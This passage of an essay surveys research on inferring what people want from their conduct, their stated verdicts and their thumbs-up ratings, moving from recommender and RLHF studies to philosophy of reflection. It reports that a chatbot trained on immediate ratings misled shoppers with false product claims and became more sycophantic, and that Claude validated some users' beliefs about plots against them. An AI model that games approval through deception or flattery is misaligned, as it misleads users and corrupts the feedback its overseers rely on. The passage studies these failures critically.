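Many systems mix conduct and verdicts. They store every click, rating and answer as a comparison in which one option beat another, and fit a single reward to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but that the learning system never receives. Examples include who is answering, a passing error, or which of several objectives the person had in mind.

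"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that fitting a standard Boltzmann-type model to comparisons that mix different objectives ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common. Suppose a user's conduct always favors videos over a documentary and a documentary over a novel, and her verdicts always favor the reverse. If half the comparisons of each pair come from her conduct and half from her verdicts, every option has a Borda count of one half, so the model ranks them equally.

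| Option | Place in conduct | Place in verdicts | Score if 60% of the data are conduct | Score if 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | First | Third | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Documentary | Second | Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Novel | Third | First | 0.4 | 0.6 |

As with the pooled evenings and answers, the winner depends on how much of each kind of data the app has logged. The documentary never wins outright, whatever the mixture, yet it might be the best compromise. Suppose, by each standard, her favorite is worth 10, the documentary 9 and the last option 0. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, the documentary averages 9, videos 6 and the novel 4. The system can't learn this because each comparison records only which option won, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

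A source's influence depends on how much the options in it vary, as well as on its volume. In the simulations by Helveston and colleagues, even a large number of purchases gave little information about the weights when they came from a few sets of products, while survey questions that varied the attributes gave a lot. An app might therefore learn more about how the user trades ease against worth from fifty varied questions than from a year of similar evenings.

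Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect that something is missing. Their method gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and calculates how much of the variation in scores comes from the options themselves. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot responses. In half of the data, people had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. One version of the method attributed 89 percent of the variation to the responses when given only the helpfulness data, and 77 percent when given only the harmlessness data. When it was given both without labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53 percent.

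On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data gave the harmful answer the higher score 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one trained on the mixture. The figure fell to 13 percent when Siththaranjan and colleagues had one version of their method score each response near the bottom of its range of possible scores.

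An app's designer could tell from a drop like the one from 89 to 53 percent that the data mix several things, but the cause could equally be two people sharing an account. The easier remedy is to record whether each observation is a choice or an answer. The designer could then see the conflict, but would still have to work out what it means.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

So far the observer has only collected what people do and say. The observer can also show people that the two conflict and see which one they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They used principles that economists regard as basic to rational choice. One is that if you pick an option from a menu of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Another is transitivity: if you choose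 A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C.

The experiment had three stages. In the first, people decided whether to let each of six principles make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They made the same decision about six opposite rules, such as one that picks C over A in the transitivity case, as a control for whether people would endorse any rule they saw. In the second stage, people answered 33 questions about which of two or three gambles they preferred. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was, and the instructions did not recommend any of these options.

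About 85 percent of people accepted each principle, and about 10 percent accepted its opposite. People who accepted a principle were no better at following it. They violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be chance. The first two rows of the table show what people did about the conflicts. The last two rows come from a later online experiment with 500 people, which tested only the independence principle. This principle requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in equal proportion, with a third.

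| Rule | Conflicts | Left both as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six principles | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six principles usually did so by correcting their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that those choices were mistakes by the person's own standards. If people had been following whatever rule was on the screen, they would have treated the opposites of these principles the same way, but they more often dropped those rules.

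The online results weaken this conclusion, because participants there treated independence and its opposite almost identically. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose independence as a hard test, since it is probably the most complex of the six principles, and online participants tend to pay less attention. Even in the laboratory, the results varied a great deal between principles. People changed their choices in 78 percent of conflicts with the principle about removing an option, but in only 29 percent of conflicts with the principle that one should take the gamble with the better chances of a high prize, although that was the principle most of them had accepted. People left conflicts alone 31 percent of the time at their first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at their last, so some may have been tired, though this difference too could be chance. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*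 (2026) counts only a handful of experiments of this kind and describes a second approach that confronts people with their violations more directly.

A revision shows whether the person thinks their click or their answer was wrong, which a log of clicks and answers doesn't show. Revising is still behavior, though, so it doesn't refute the theorem about planners and rewards. To treat the revised choice as the better guide, Nielsen and Rehbeck have to make a mild normative assumption, that people reveal more of what they want when they have more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to be careful with this assumption. When psychologists argued with people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, some people changed their minds about which answer was rational, so a revision can reflect the influence of whoever presented the conflict.

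An app could show the user her ten evenings beside her ten morning answers and let her withdraw the answers, make a different plan for next week, or change nothing. If she withdraws the answers, she probably gave them for show or out of habit. If she changes her plan and keeps to it, watching the videos looks more like a slip. If she understands the conflict and still changes nothing month after month, a second objective becomes more plausible. But she could also, like Max, the ethics professor, have knowingly settled for less than she thinks best.

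In the experiment on gambles, nobody had to resist anything to make a correction, but a user who revises next week's plan at breakfast still has to carry it out at night. The app should therefore show her the same comparison at eleven in the evening, when the videos are within reach. If she favors reading both times, she has good grounds for calling her evening viewing a mistake. If she favors reading at breakfast and videos at night, her two considered corrections contradict each other, and the designer needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one.

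## What happens when systems optimize conduct or quick approval

Few apps ask their users to settle such conflicts. Most rank what they show by how likely the user is to click, watch or reply, because they have enormous records of conduct and very few answers to questions, and because more viewing brings in more advertising money. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this practice can harm users even if a platform cares only about their welfare, because it rests on a mistaken idea of what conduct reveals.

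### A session in two phases

In their model, one user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. An automatic system 1 and a deliberate system 2 both respond to each item. The model describes the situation with four numbers.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Average value of an item to system 2, as long as it wants more | 1.2 |
| $q$ | Span: the chance after each item that system 2 wants another | 0.9 |
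| $p$ | Pull: the chance that an item grips system 1, so that the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop | Varies |
| $W$ | What the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes | 1 |

In the first phase of a session, system 2 is still interested, and each item leaves the user better off by $v - W$ on average. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grip system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs her $W$, because system 2 gets nothing from it. Her expected utility $U$ and expected session length $L$ are therefore

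$$U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 foresees all this, so she opens the app only if $U$ is not negative.

| Pull $p$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how strongly its content pulls users to continue, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user no better off than if she had stayed away. An engineer who tracked only session length would see steady improvement as the pull increased, until the user suddenly quit.

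### What session length leaves out

Suppose the platform tries a new ranking and sessions grow from 10 items to 11. A rise in pull from 0 to 1/2 would have this effect and halve the user's utility. But a rise in span from 0.9 to about 0.91 would also add one item, and would raise her utility to 2.2. The engineers would learn from a randomized test only that sessions had grown by one item.

Session length doesn't depend on $v$. If the videos improved and $v$ rose to 1.5, a user who felt no pull would get 5 units from a session instead of 2, but her sessions would still average ten items. Sessions can also get longer for a bad reason unrelated to system 1. With no pull and a stream with $v = 1.05$ and $q = 0.95$, her sessions would average 20 items and give her a utility of 1, half of what she gets from ten better items. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a long series of instructional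 videos where one short video would have been enough.

Content that grips people is often content they are glad to have seen, so a strong pull isn't always bad. Suppose value rises with pull, so that $v = 1.2 + 0.4p$. Utility then climbs from 2 with no pull to 3 at $p = 1/2$, before falling to 0 at about $p = 0.84$. Session length keeps rising over the same range, from 10 to 11 and then to about 15.4. A platform that tried to eliminate all the viewing its users regret would also do badly, since it would choose content with no pull and give up a third of the available utility.

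Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a platform that maximizes engagement, measured by session length, gives the user close to the best stream available if no content has much pull and all of it has nearly the same value. For example, if $p$ never exceeds 0.05, $v$ always lies within 0.01 of 1.2, and she would view ten items of the best stream, the platform's choice lowers her utility by at most about 0.26 from about 2. They compare such content to salad, which a host can keep refilling without harming the guests, and content with a strong pull to potato chips.

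A platform needs evidence from outside the session to find out which kind of content it has. It could survey users later to see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. It could also count how many people stop coming while those who remain stay longer. Or it could turn on autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user intervenes, and see what people watch more of. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably has the stronger pull. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can draw that conclusion only with some prior idea of how autoplay affects people.

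Like the donut and kale model, all these results treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues state openly but don't derive. The formula gives no weight to what system 1 gets from the extra items. If it counted that as 1 unit per extra item, the extra viewing would leave the user no worse off, and a session would be worth 2 to her however strong the pull. She would still stop opening the app at the same point, because system 2 makes that decision, and the platform's records would be the same, but quitting would be a mistake.

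### The inversion problem

The same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig later named the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). They use the term for any task whose goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, when the data record only behavior. They compare the designer to a submarine commander who can't see out and can measure only how long sound waves take to return. She can calculate distances from those times because she knows from physics how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that knowledge, she couldn't work out how far away anything was, even with a million more echoes. Similarly, more clicks can improve predictions of the next click without showing what the person wanted.

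Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always kept only a few small bags in the house. Since he finishes every bag, the pantry starts to order large ones, and then more of them. It predicts very well what he will eat, but its orders undo the limit he had set himself.

Another example is an algorithm that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. It also learns their mistakes, and radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A tired radiologist, like someone who misjudges a logic puzzle, has one objective and a bias. The pantry's owner is harder to classify. He keeps the small bags because he doesn't want to live without Doritos, and his arrangement partly satisfies both sides of him. Calling both cases inversion problems suggests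 that a single mental state causes the behavior in each, but that is in dispute for the pantry. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors are aware of this, and explain in a footnote that by preferences they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They doubt that anyone could measure true preferences.

### Tweets that people engage with and tweets they want

Twitter was a good place to compare engagement with what users say they want, because they could choose between a timeline ranked by predicted engagement and one showing the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each person's two timelines. They shuffled these tweets together and asked the user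 about every one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers ordinarily vary.

| What users reported | Difference in the engagement timeline |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
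| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Feeling angry after reading | +0.27 |
| Feeling happy after reading | +0.12 |
| Feeling better about the other political side | −0.17 |

Users rated the engagement timeline slightly higher overall, so the results don't show that ranking by conduct generally gives people what they don't want. The advantage is small, though, given that Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, however, ranking by conduct selected angrier and more hostile tweets than chronological order would have, and users said they wanted fewer like them.

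Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline made up of each user's ten highest-rated tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from having fewer tweets that attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. An earlier study of Facebook had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, unlike the more automatic biases in the Facebook study. If so, a platform that ranked by stated preferences would satisfy that preference too.

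Nobody used the simulated timeline, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. Participants also answered immediately after each tweet, so their answers are closer to momentary approval than to reflective endorsement.

### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommenders based on people's actual and ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used people's reactions to 42 of the articles to train one algorithm to predict their "actual" answers for the other ten, and a second to predict their "ideal" answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles and were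 then recommended one of the remaining ten. This was either the article the first algorithm predicted they would most actually want to read, the one the second predicted they would most ideally want to read, or one chosen at random.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms disagreed. For example, the algorithm for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the one for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People could choose the recommended article or let the researchers draw one of ten at random. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article and rate it on seven-point scales.

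| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People chose and enjoyed one kind of article but felt better off after reading articles that matched their ideals. They would also have paid about a fifth more for the service that followed those ideals. A system that learned only from choices and enjoyment would have recommended the first kind, such as the article about the paternity scandal.

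The case for ideal preferences is weaker than the table suggests. Sixty percent of the people who received an ideal recommendation preferred a random draw to reading it, and outside an experiment they could have skipped it. Both kinds of personalized recommendation also beat the random one on every measure, including whether people felt better off, so catering to actual wants did people some good. Khambatta and colleagues collected the ratings right after reading and did not ask again later. Someone who has just finished an article on pensions may feel better off without ever changing her pension, and people may take "better off" as a question about what is worthwhile.

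Other experimenters have induced people to stop using social media. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, these people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. One of the studies they cite, *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, documents self-control problems with social media and suggests that habit may play a large part in overuse. These findings are hard to reconcile with the session model, in which nobody opens an app that leaves them worse off. If some users are happier without social media, they either misjudge how a session will affect them or find it hard to break the habit, and the model allows for neither.

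### Learning from return visits

People may open an app more deliberately than they keep scrolling through it. If so, when they come back could reveal what the length of their sessions doesn't. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a team at Meta, turned this idea into a method of inference. In their model, every visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns, and the increase has two parts. The part due to system 1's gratification fades quickly, while the part due to real utility fades slowly. If the user has visited once, the rate of new visits after a further time $t$ is

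$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 t} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the average numbers of further visits that each part directly prompts, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast each part fades. (These symbols are unrelated to noise or present bias.) The effects of past visits add up. In most of the team's simulations $\beta_1$ is 4 and $\beta_2$ is 1, so after one unit of time 2 percent of system 1's effect remains, compared with 37 percent of system 2's. A visit after a long gap is therefore better evidence of utility than one a few minutes after the last.

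Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method recovers both parts and the kinds of content that drive them. The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds and the content to vary enough. It also requires that what the app shows not depend on when the user visited before, although real recommenders constantly adjust to past visits. In simulations, recommending content based on a mixture of both systems' tastes, as an engagement-based ranking might, gave the user little more than half the available utility when the tastes were even mildly opposed. This approach did much better when the tastes agreed, and improved steadily as the share of useful content on the platform grew.

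The team generated all the data in these tests from its own model. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app twenty times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many visits, although the team suggests that a platform could pool data from similar users. A more basic problem is that the method separates an effect that fades quickly from one that lasts, and assumes that the lasting one is utility. A smoker may return to the same tobacconist for forty years while wishing he could stop. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. They also cite evidence that people tend to keep using services that are useful to them, so return visits are a reasonable signal of utility for most users, though not for those with the worst compulsions.

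### The thumbs-up as a third signal

Companies train language-model assistants partly on people's ratings and comparisons of answers, and many assistants let users tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each tap records approval or disapproval in the moment. Unlike conduct, it doesn't commit the user to anything, and it comes too early to count as reflective endorsement.

In the original example, a designer who treats approval as more of the same evidence can reverse the result. Suppose the video user taps the thumbs-up on seven of the eight evenings when she watches videos. Her book has no such button, so she can't register approval of reading. Pooling her evenings and morning answers gave nine signals for videos, eleven for reading and an estimate of $-0.20$. If the app adds the seven taps as further signals for videos, the count becomes sixteen to eleven and the estimate becomes $+0.37$. The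 taps all come from evenings that the app had already counted, and none of them compares a video with a book.

An assistant's answer can also influence the rating it receives. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating her own prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that prediction. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for making shoppers too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens and whether ratings made with hindsight would prevent it.

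Researchers trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers. One learned from ratings given at the end of each conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the buyer discovering that a new television lacked the resolution they needed. A larger language model played the shoppers, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Its simulations could be wrong, but the chatbot couldn't make them more favorable through what it said, so it couldn't improve its ratings by misleading the shopper.

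Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but the products' features were hidden, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. People rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchase. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as $-1$. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

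| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company looking only at the first ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally good. But people who used the one trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In one exchange, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. For this chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's first ratings and how well they had chosen.

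The training also affected behavior outside shopping, though sometimes only slightly. One standard test measures sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Lower scores are better. The original model scored 68.5 percent, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0 percent, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 66.7 percent. Differences in accuracy were larger, and the version trained on hindsight ratings again did best.

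Hindsight helped in this experiment because people learned a fact. A shopper who wanted an 8K television wanted one both before and after the purchase, so the difference between her two ratings didn't reflect a conflict between objectives. The video user, however, already knows what an evening of videos is like, and watching a simulation of it first would tell her little. If she approves at eleven at night and disapproves in the morning, missing information is unlikely to be the reason.

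### Conversations that users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs or to leave moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

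Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Much of the risk of false beliefs came from sycophancy. In one group of conversations, users described plots against them and asked whether they were crazy, and Claude told them they were right about the plots. In others, users asked for a verdict on a partner or the exact words of a message, and accepted Claude's answer with little argument.

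The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users' ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that they had acted on Claude's moral judgments or followed its scripts. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their conduct had matched their approval in the moment, but they rejected both afterwards.

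False beliefs were an exception to this reversal. Sharma and colleagues report that most users who had acted on a false belief confirmed by Claude kept believing it and did not express regret. Asking them again a month later might not have helped, because they still might not have known that the belief was false.

The study can't show that riskier answers cause higher ratings. Users choose whether to rate, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody saw how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The classification was also approximate. The model's judgment fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Some support comes from a test on artificial prompts, in which a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the response with more potential for disempowerment.

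Even if users do prefer such answers, their preference isn't necessarily shortsighted. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but might also reflect a lasting desire to defer. They think deferring is not in itself disempowering, and that adults sometimes hand over authority willingly. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, says Claude's influence on personal decisions is helpful in the vast majority of cases. A woman who asks Claude to word a painful message to her brother may still be relieved a month later that she didn't have to write it. Another may come to wish she had found her own words. Both may have given the answer a thumbs-up and sent the message, so neither their ratings nor their conduct would tell them apart.

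## When conduct is wiser than the verdict

The model of app sessions and the donut and kale model both take a person's considered preferences as the standard and count conduct that departs from them as error. Someone who wanted to defend the assumption could argue as follows:

1. When people reflect, they take account of more of what matters to a choice than they do when they act.
2. The verdict they reach expresses their own values, and an impulse that defeats it does not.
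3. The self that reflects cares about the person's whole life and the self that acts cares only about the moment, so it is fair to side with the self that reflects.
4. If people reasoned without error and had full self-control, they would do what they judge best.

These premises would imply that when a person's conduct conflicts with their reflective verdict, the verdict gives their real objective and the conduct is a mistake. We can call this the authority argument. It is persuasive in the case of a smoker who has wanted to quit for years. But each premise has serious counterexamples, and in some of them an assistant that followed the argument would do great harm.

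### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel that he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels miserable because he is sure he has done wrong.

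Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means every kind of fellow-feeling. He points out that all of Huck's reasons support his conscience, and only his feelings oppose it. Huck thinks about Miss Watson's property and what he owes her, looks for an excuse and doesn't find one. By the usual signs, his decision to turn Jim in is the reflective verdict and his lie to the men is the lapse. An assistant that accepted the authority argument would therefore have helped Huck turn Jim in.

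Bennett recommends using feelings and principles to check each other. Principle should sometimes win, as when a mother hands her sick child to the doctor though the child screams at the sight of him. Principles can also carry people through periods when they feel mean or indifferent. Feelings can change principles in turn. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. But Bennett doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque". He thinks someone who was right to fight in the Second World War should not have let its horrors turn him into a pacifist.

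Bennett thinks Huck's conduct is better than his verdict because his sympathies happen to be kind. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit. She calls his case inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, and in the inverse kind the action is right and the judgment is wrong. In her view, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she recognizes them as moral reasons. During his weeks with Jim, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks, hopes and worries much as he does. He never draws a conclusion from this, but he starts treating Jim as a person, and even surprises himself by apologizing to him. If this perception stops him from betraying Jim, he is responding to the fact that makes betrayal wrong, even though that fact has no place in his stated opinions.

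Arpaly contrasts this with a Huck who is merely squeamish and can't bear to see a man in chains, which is how she understands Bennett's account. A squeamish Huck should find it easier to betray Jim by letter. Later in the novel, Huck writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, then thinks about their time on the river and tears the letter up. Arpaly's reading explains this better than squeamishness does, although Bennett's broad notion of sympathy could explain it too.

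Less dramatic cases are common. Arpaly describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. A system that learned his values from what he preaches would get them wrong. Conduct can also be worse than the verdict, as when someone with liberal views crosses the road to avoid a person of another race. So when conduct contradicts a verdict, the contradiction alone doesn't show which reflects more of what matters.

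### Reflection that nobody observes

A defender of the authority argument can reply that Huck never really reflected. Bennett says that Huck can't or won't think abstractly, and that it never occurs to him that a person cannot be owned. If Huck had thought harder, he would have approved of what he did. On this reply, authority belongs to the verdict a person would reach after enough good reflection, and Huck's actual verdict is only a poor estimate of it.

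The reply is plausible, but it is hard to apply for anyone who has to learn from data. If an app had asked Huck again a month later, he would probably have given the same answer. More facts would not have helped much, because he already knew Jim better than anyone else did. He lacked a moral insight, and a designer who supplied it for him would be using her own. Readers are confident about what Huck would have concluded because they already know that slavery is wrong.

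More thinking doesn't reliably produce the insight either. Jonathan Edwards, another of Bennett's examples, was an eighteenth-century theologian who wrote what Bennett considers first-rate philosophy. He argued carefully that any offense against an infinitely good God deserves infinite punishment, and that the saved will rejoice at the sight of the damned. Showing people what their principles lead to is a better test, and it is close to what changed Owen, but it can also fail. Heinrich Himmler, whom Bennett also discusses, organized the murder of millions of Jews. He knew what the corpses looked like, told his officers that it was glorious to have endured the sight and remained "decent", and kept his principles.

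No verdict that anyone has ever given could count against the claim that Edwards and Himmler would also have changed their minds after *enough* reflection. If we accept that claim, no verdict could safely guide an assistant either. A user's answers hardly constrain an assistant that may replace them with the ones it thinks she would give under ideal conditions, but an assistant that may not do so has to accept the verdict Huck actually gave.

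### Thirty more seconds of cold water

Everyday verdicts can also miss things because many of them are judgments about the past, which depend on memory. Ratings given in hindsight protected shoppers from a misleading chatbot because the shoppers had learned a fact by then. In other cases, people looking back have forgotten information they had at the time.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment with two trials. In the short trial, people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15 °C, which most of them still found painful, but less so. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the long one.

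The long trial contains all the pain of the short one, plus more. Suppose the pain is 8 on a ten-point scale for the first minute and falls steadily to 6 during the extra half minute. Under the principle that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity, adding moments of misery to an experience should make it worse overall. But when people remember an experience, they give most weight to its worst moment and its last one, and little to how long it lasted.

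| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 480 | 690 |
| Average of the worst and final moments | 8 | 7 |

Someone who chooses by the second row will repeat the long trial. Her choice agrees with her judgment in hindsight, so a test for conflict between conduct and verdicts would not detect a problem. But if the researchers had let her take her hand out after 60 seconds, she probably would have, and that would have been better evidence of how much the water hurt.

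She isn't obviously making a mistake. People live with their memories for much longer than 30 seconds, and some may care about how an experience ends for its own sake. *More pain or less?* (Broome 1996) raises the same question about doctors, who can sometimes prolong a painful procedure so that it ends less badly. The patient would suffer more pain but judge the whole episode less bad. Here, though, the reflection that might correct the verdict is easy to arrange, as it would not have been for Huck. A researcher can describe the two trials side by side, "the first minute is identical, and one of them then continues", and ask again.

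The video user's morning answers may have the same weakness. If she enjoys two hours of videos and then scrolls miserably for ten minutes because she is too tired to get up, she may remember the evening mainly by its end. Her verdict that reading would have been better would then fit the last ten minutes but be too harsh on the evening as a whole. An app could check by asking her a few times during the evening how much she was enjoying herself. Her answers might also show that she needs help stopping at eleven rather than watching less.

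### Which self should win?

Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen and why, but he begs not to be burned. Three sailors hold him down. Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, at first thought this an easy case, since he would thank the sailors afterwards if he were Ahab. Then he began to wonder what his thanks would prove, since he might withdraw them if the doctors told him that his other leg needed the same treatment.

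Schelling also distrusts his own confidence that Ahab should be burned, because he is not about to be burned himself. He makes the same point about the self that sets the alarm clock, which seems to understand the discomfort of leaving a warm bed but isn't in bed. People write about self-control when they are awake and comfortable, so the self that would rather sleep "goes unrepresented". This challenges the premise that the reflective self speaks fairly for the whole life. The video user's morning self wants an evening of reading that, in effect, somebody else will have to do after a long day.

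Schelling's hardest case is a patient who begs every night to be allowed to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. The daytime self may have forgotten the suffering, or the night self may be feeling a gloom that passes by morning. He suggests that looking for the authentic self may be the wrong approach, because "both selves can be authentic". The problem is then how to be fair to two selves that need opposite things.

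This changes what a designer should calculate. Suppose that reading instead of watching videos would benefit the user's morning self by 3 units and harm her evening self by 4. A designer who thinks only one self is authentic, and is 80 percent sure it is the morning self, compares an expected gain of $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ with an expected loss of $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ and favors reading. If both selves are authentic, the designer should compare the full gain of 3 with the full loss of 4, which favors videos.

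Schelling doubts that anyone can put such numbers on a common scale. He says he could no more weigh an hour of his own agony against the rest of his life than he could weigh one man's agony against another man's life. In practice, he thinks, we take sides, and he finds himself on the side of the Ahab who wants to live. Read (2006) later gave an article on the ethics of self-command the title *Which side are you on?*

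American law generally refuses to help an earlier self bind a later one. Schelling points out that a weight-loss clinic can't hold a client who asks to leave, even if he signed up so that it would. He sees this as a gap and thinks cautious experiments might be worthwhile. But he worries that the wrong self might make its commitment first, and that employers and courts might pressure people into "voluntary" restrictions. He finds some cases easy, though, and thinks that if a man freezing to death in the woods drowsily asks to be left alone, we should ignore his request.

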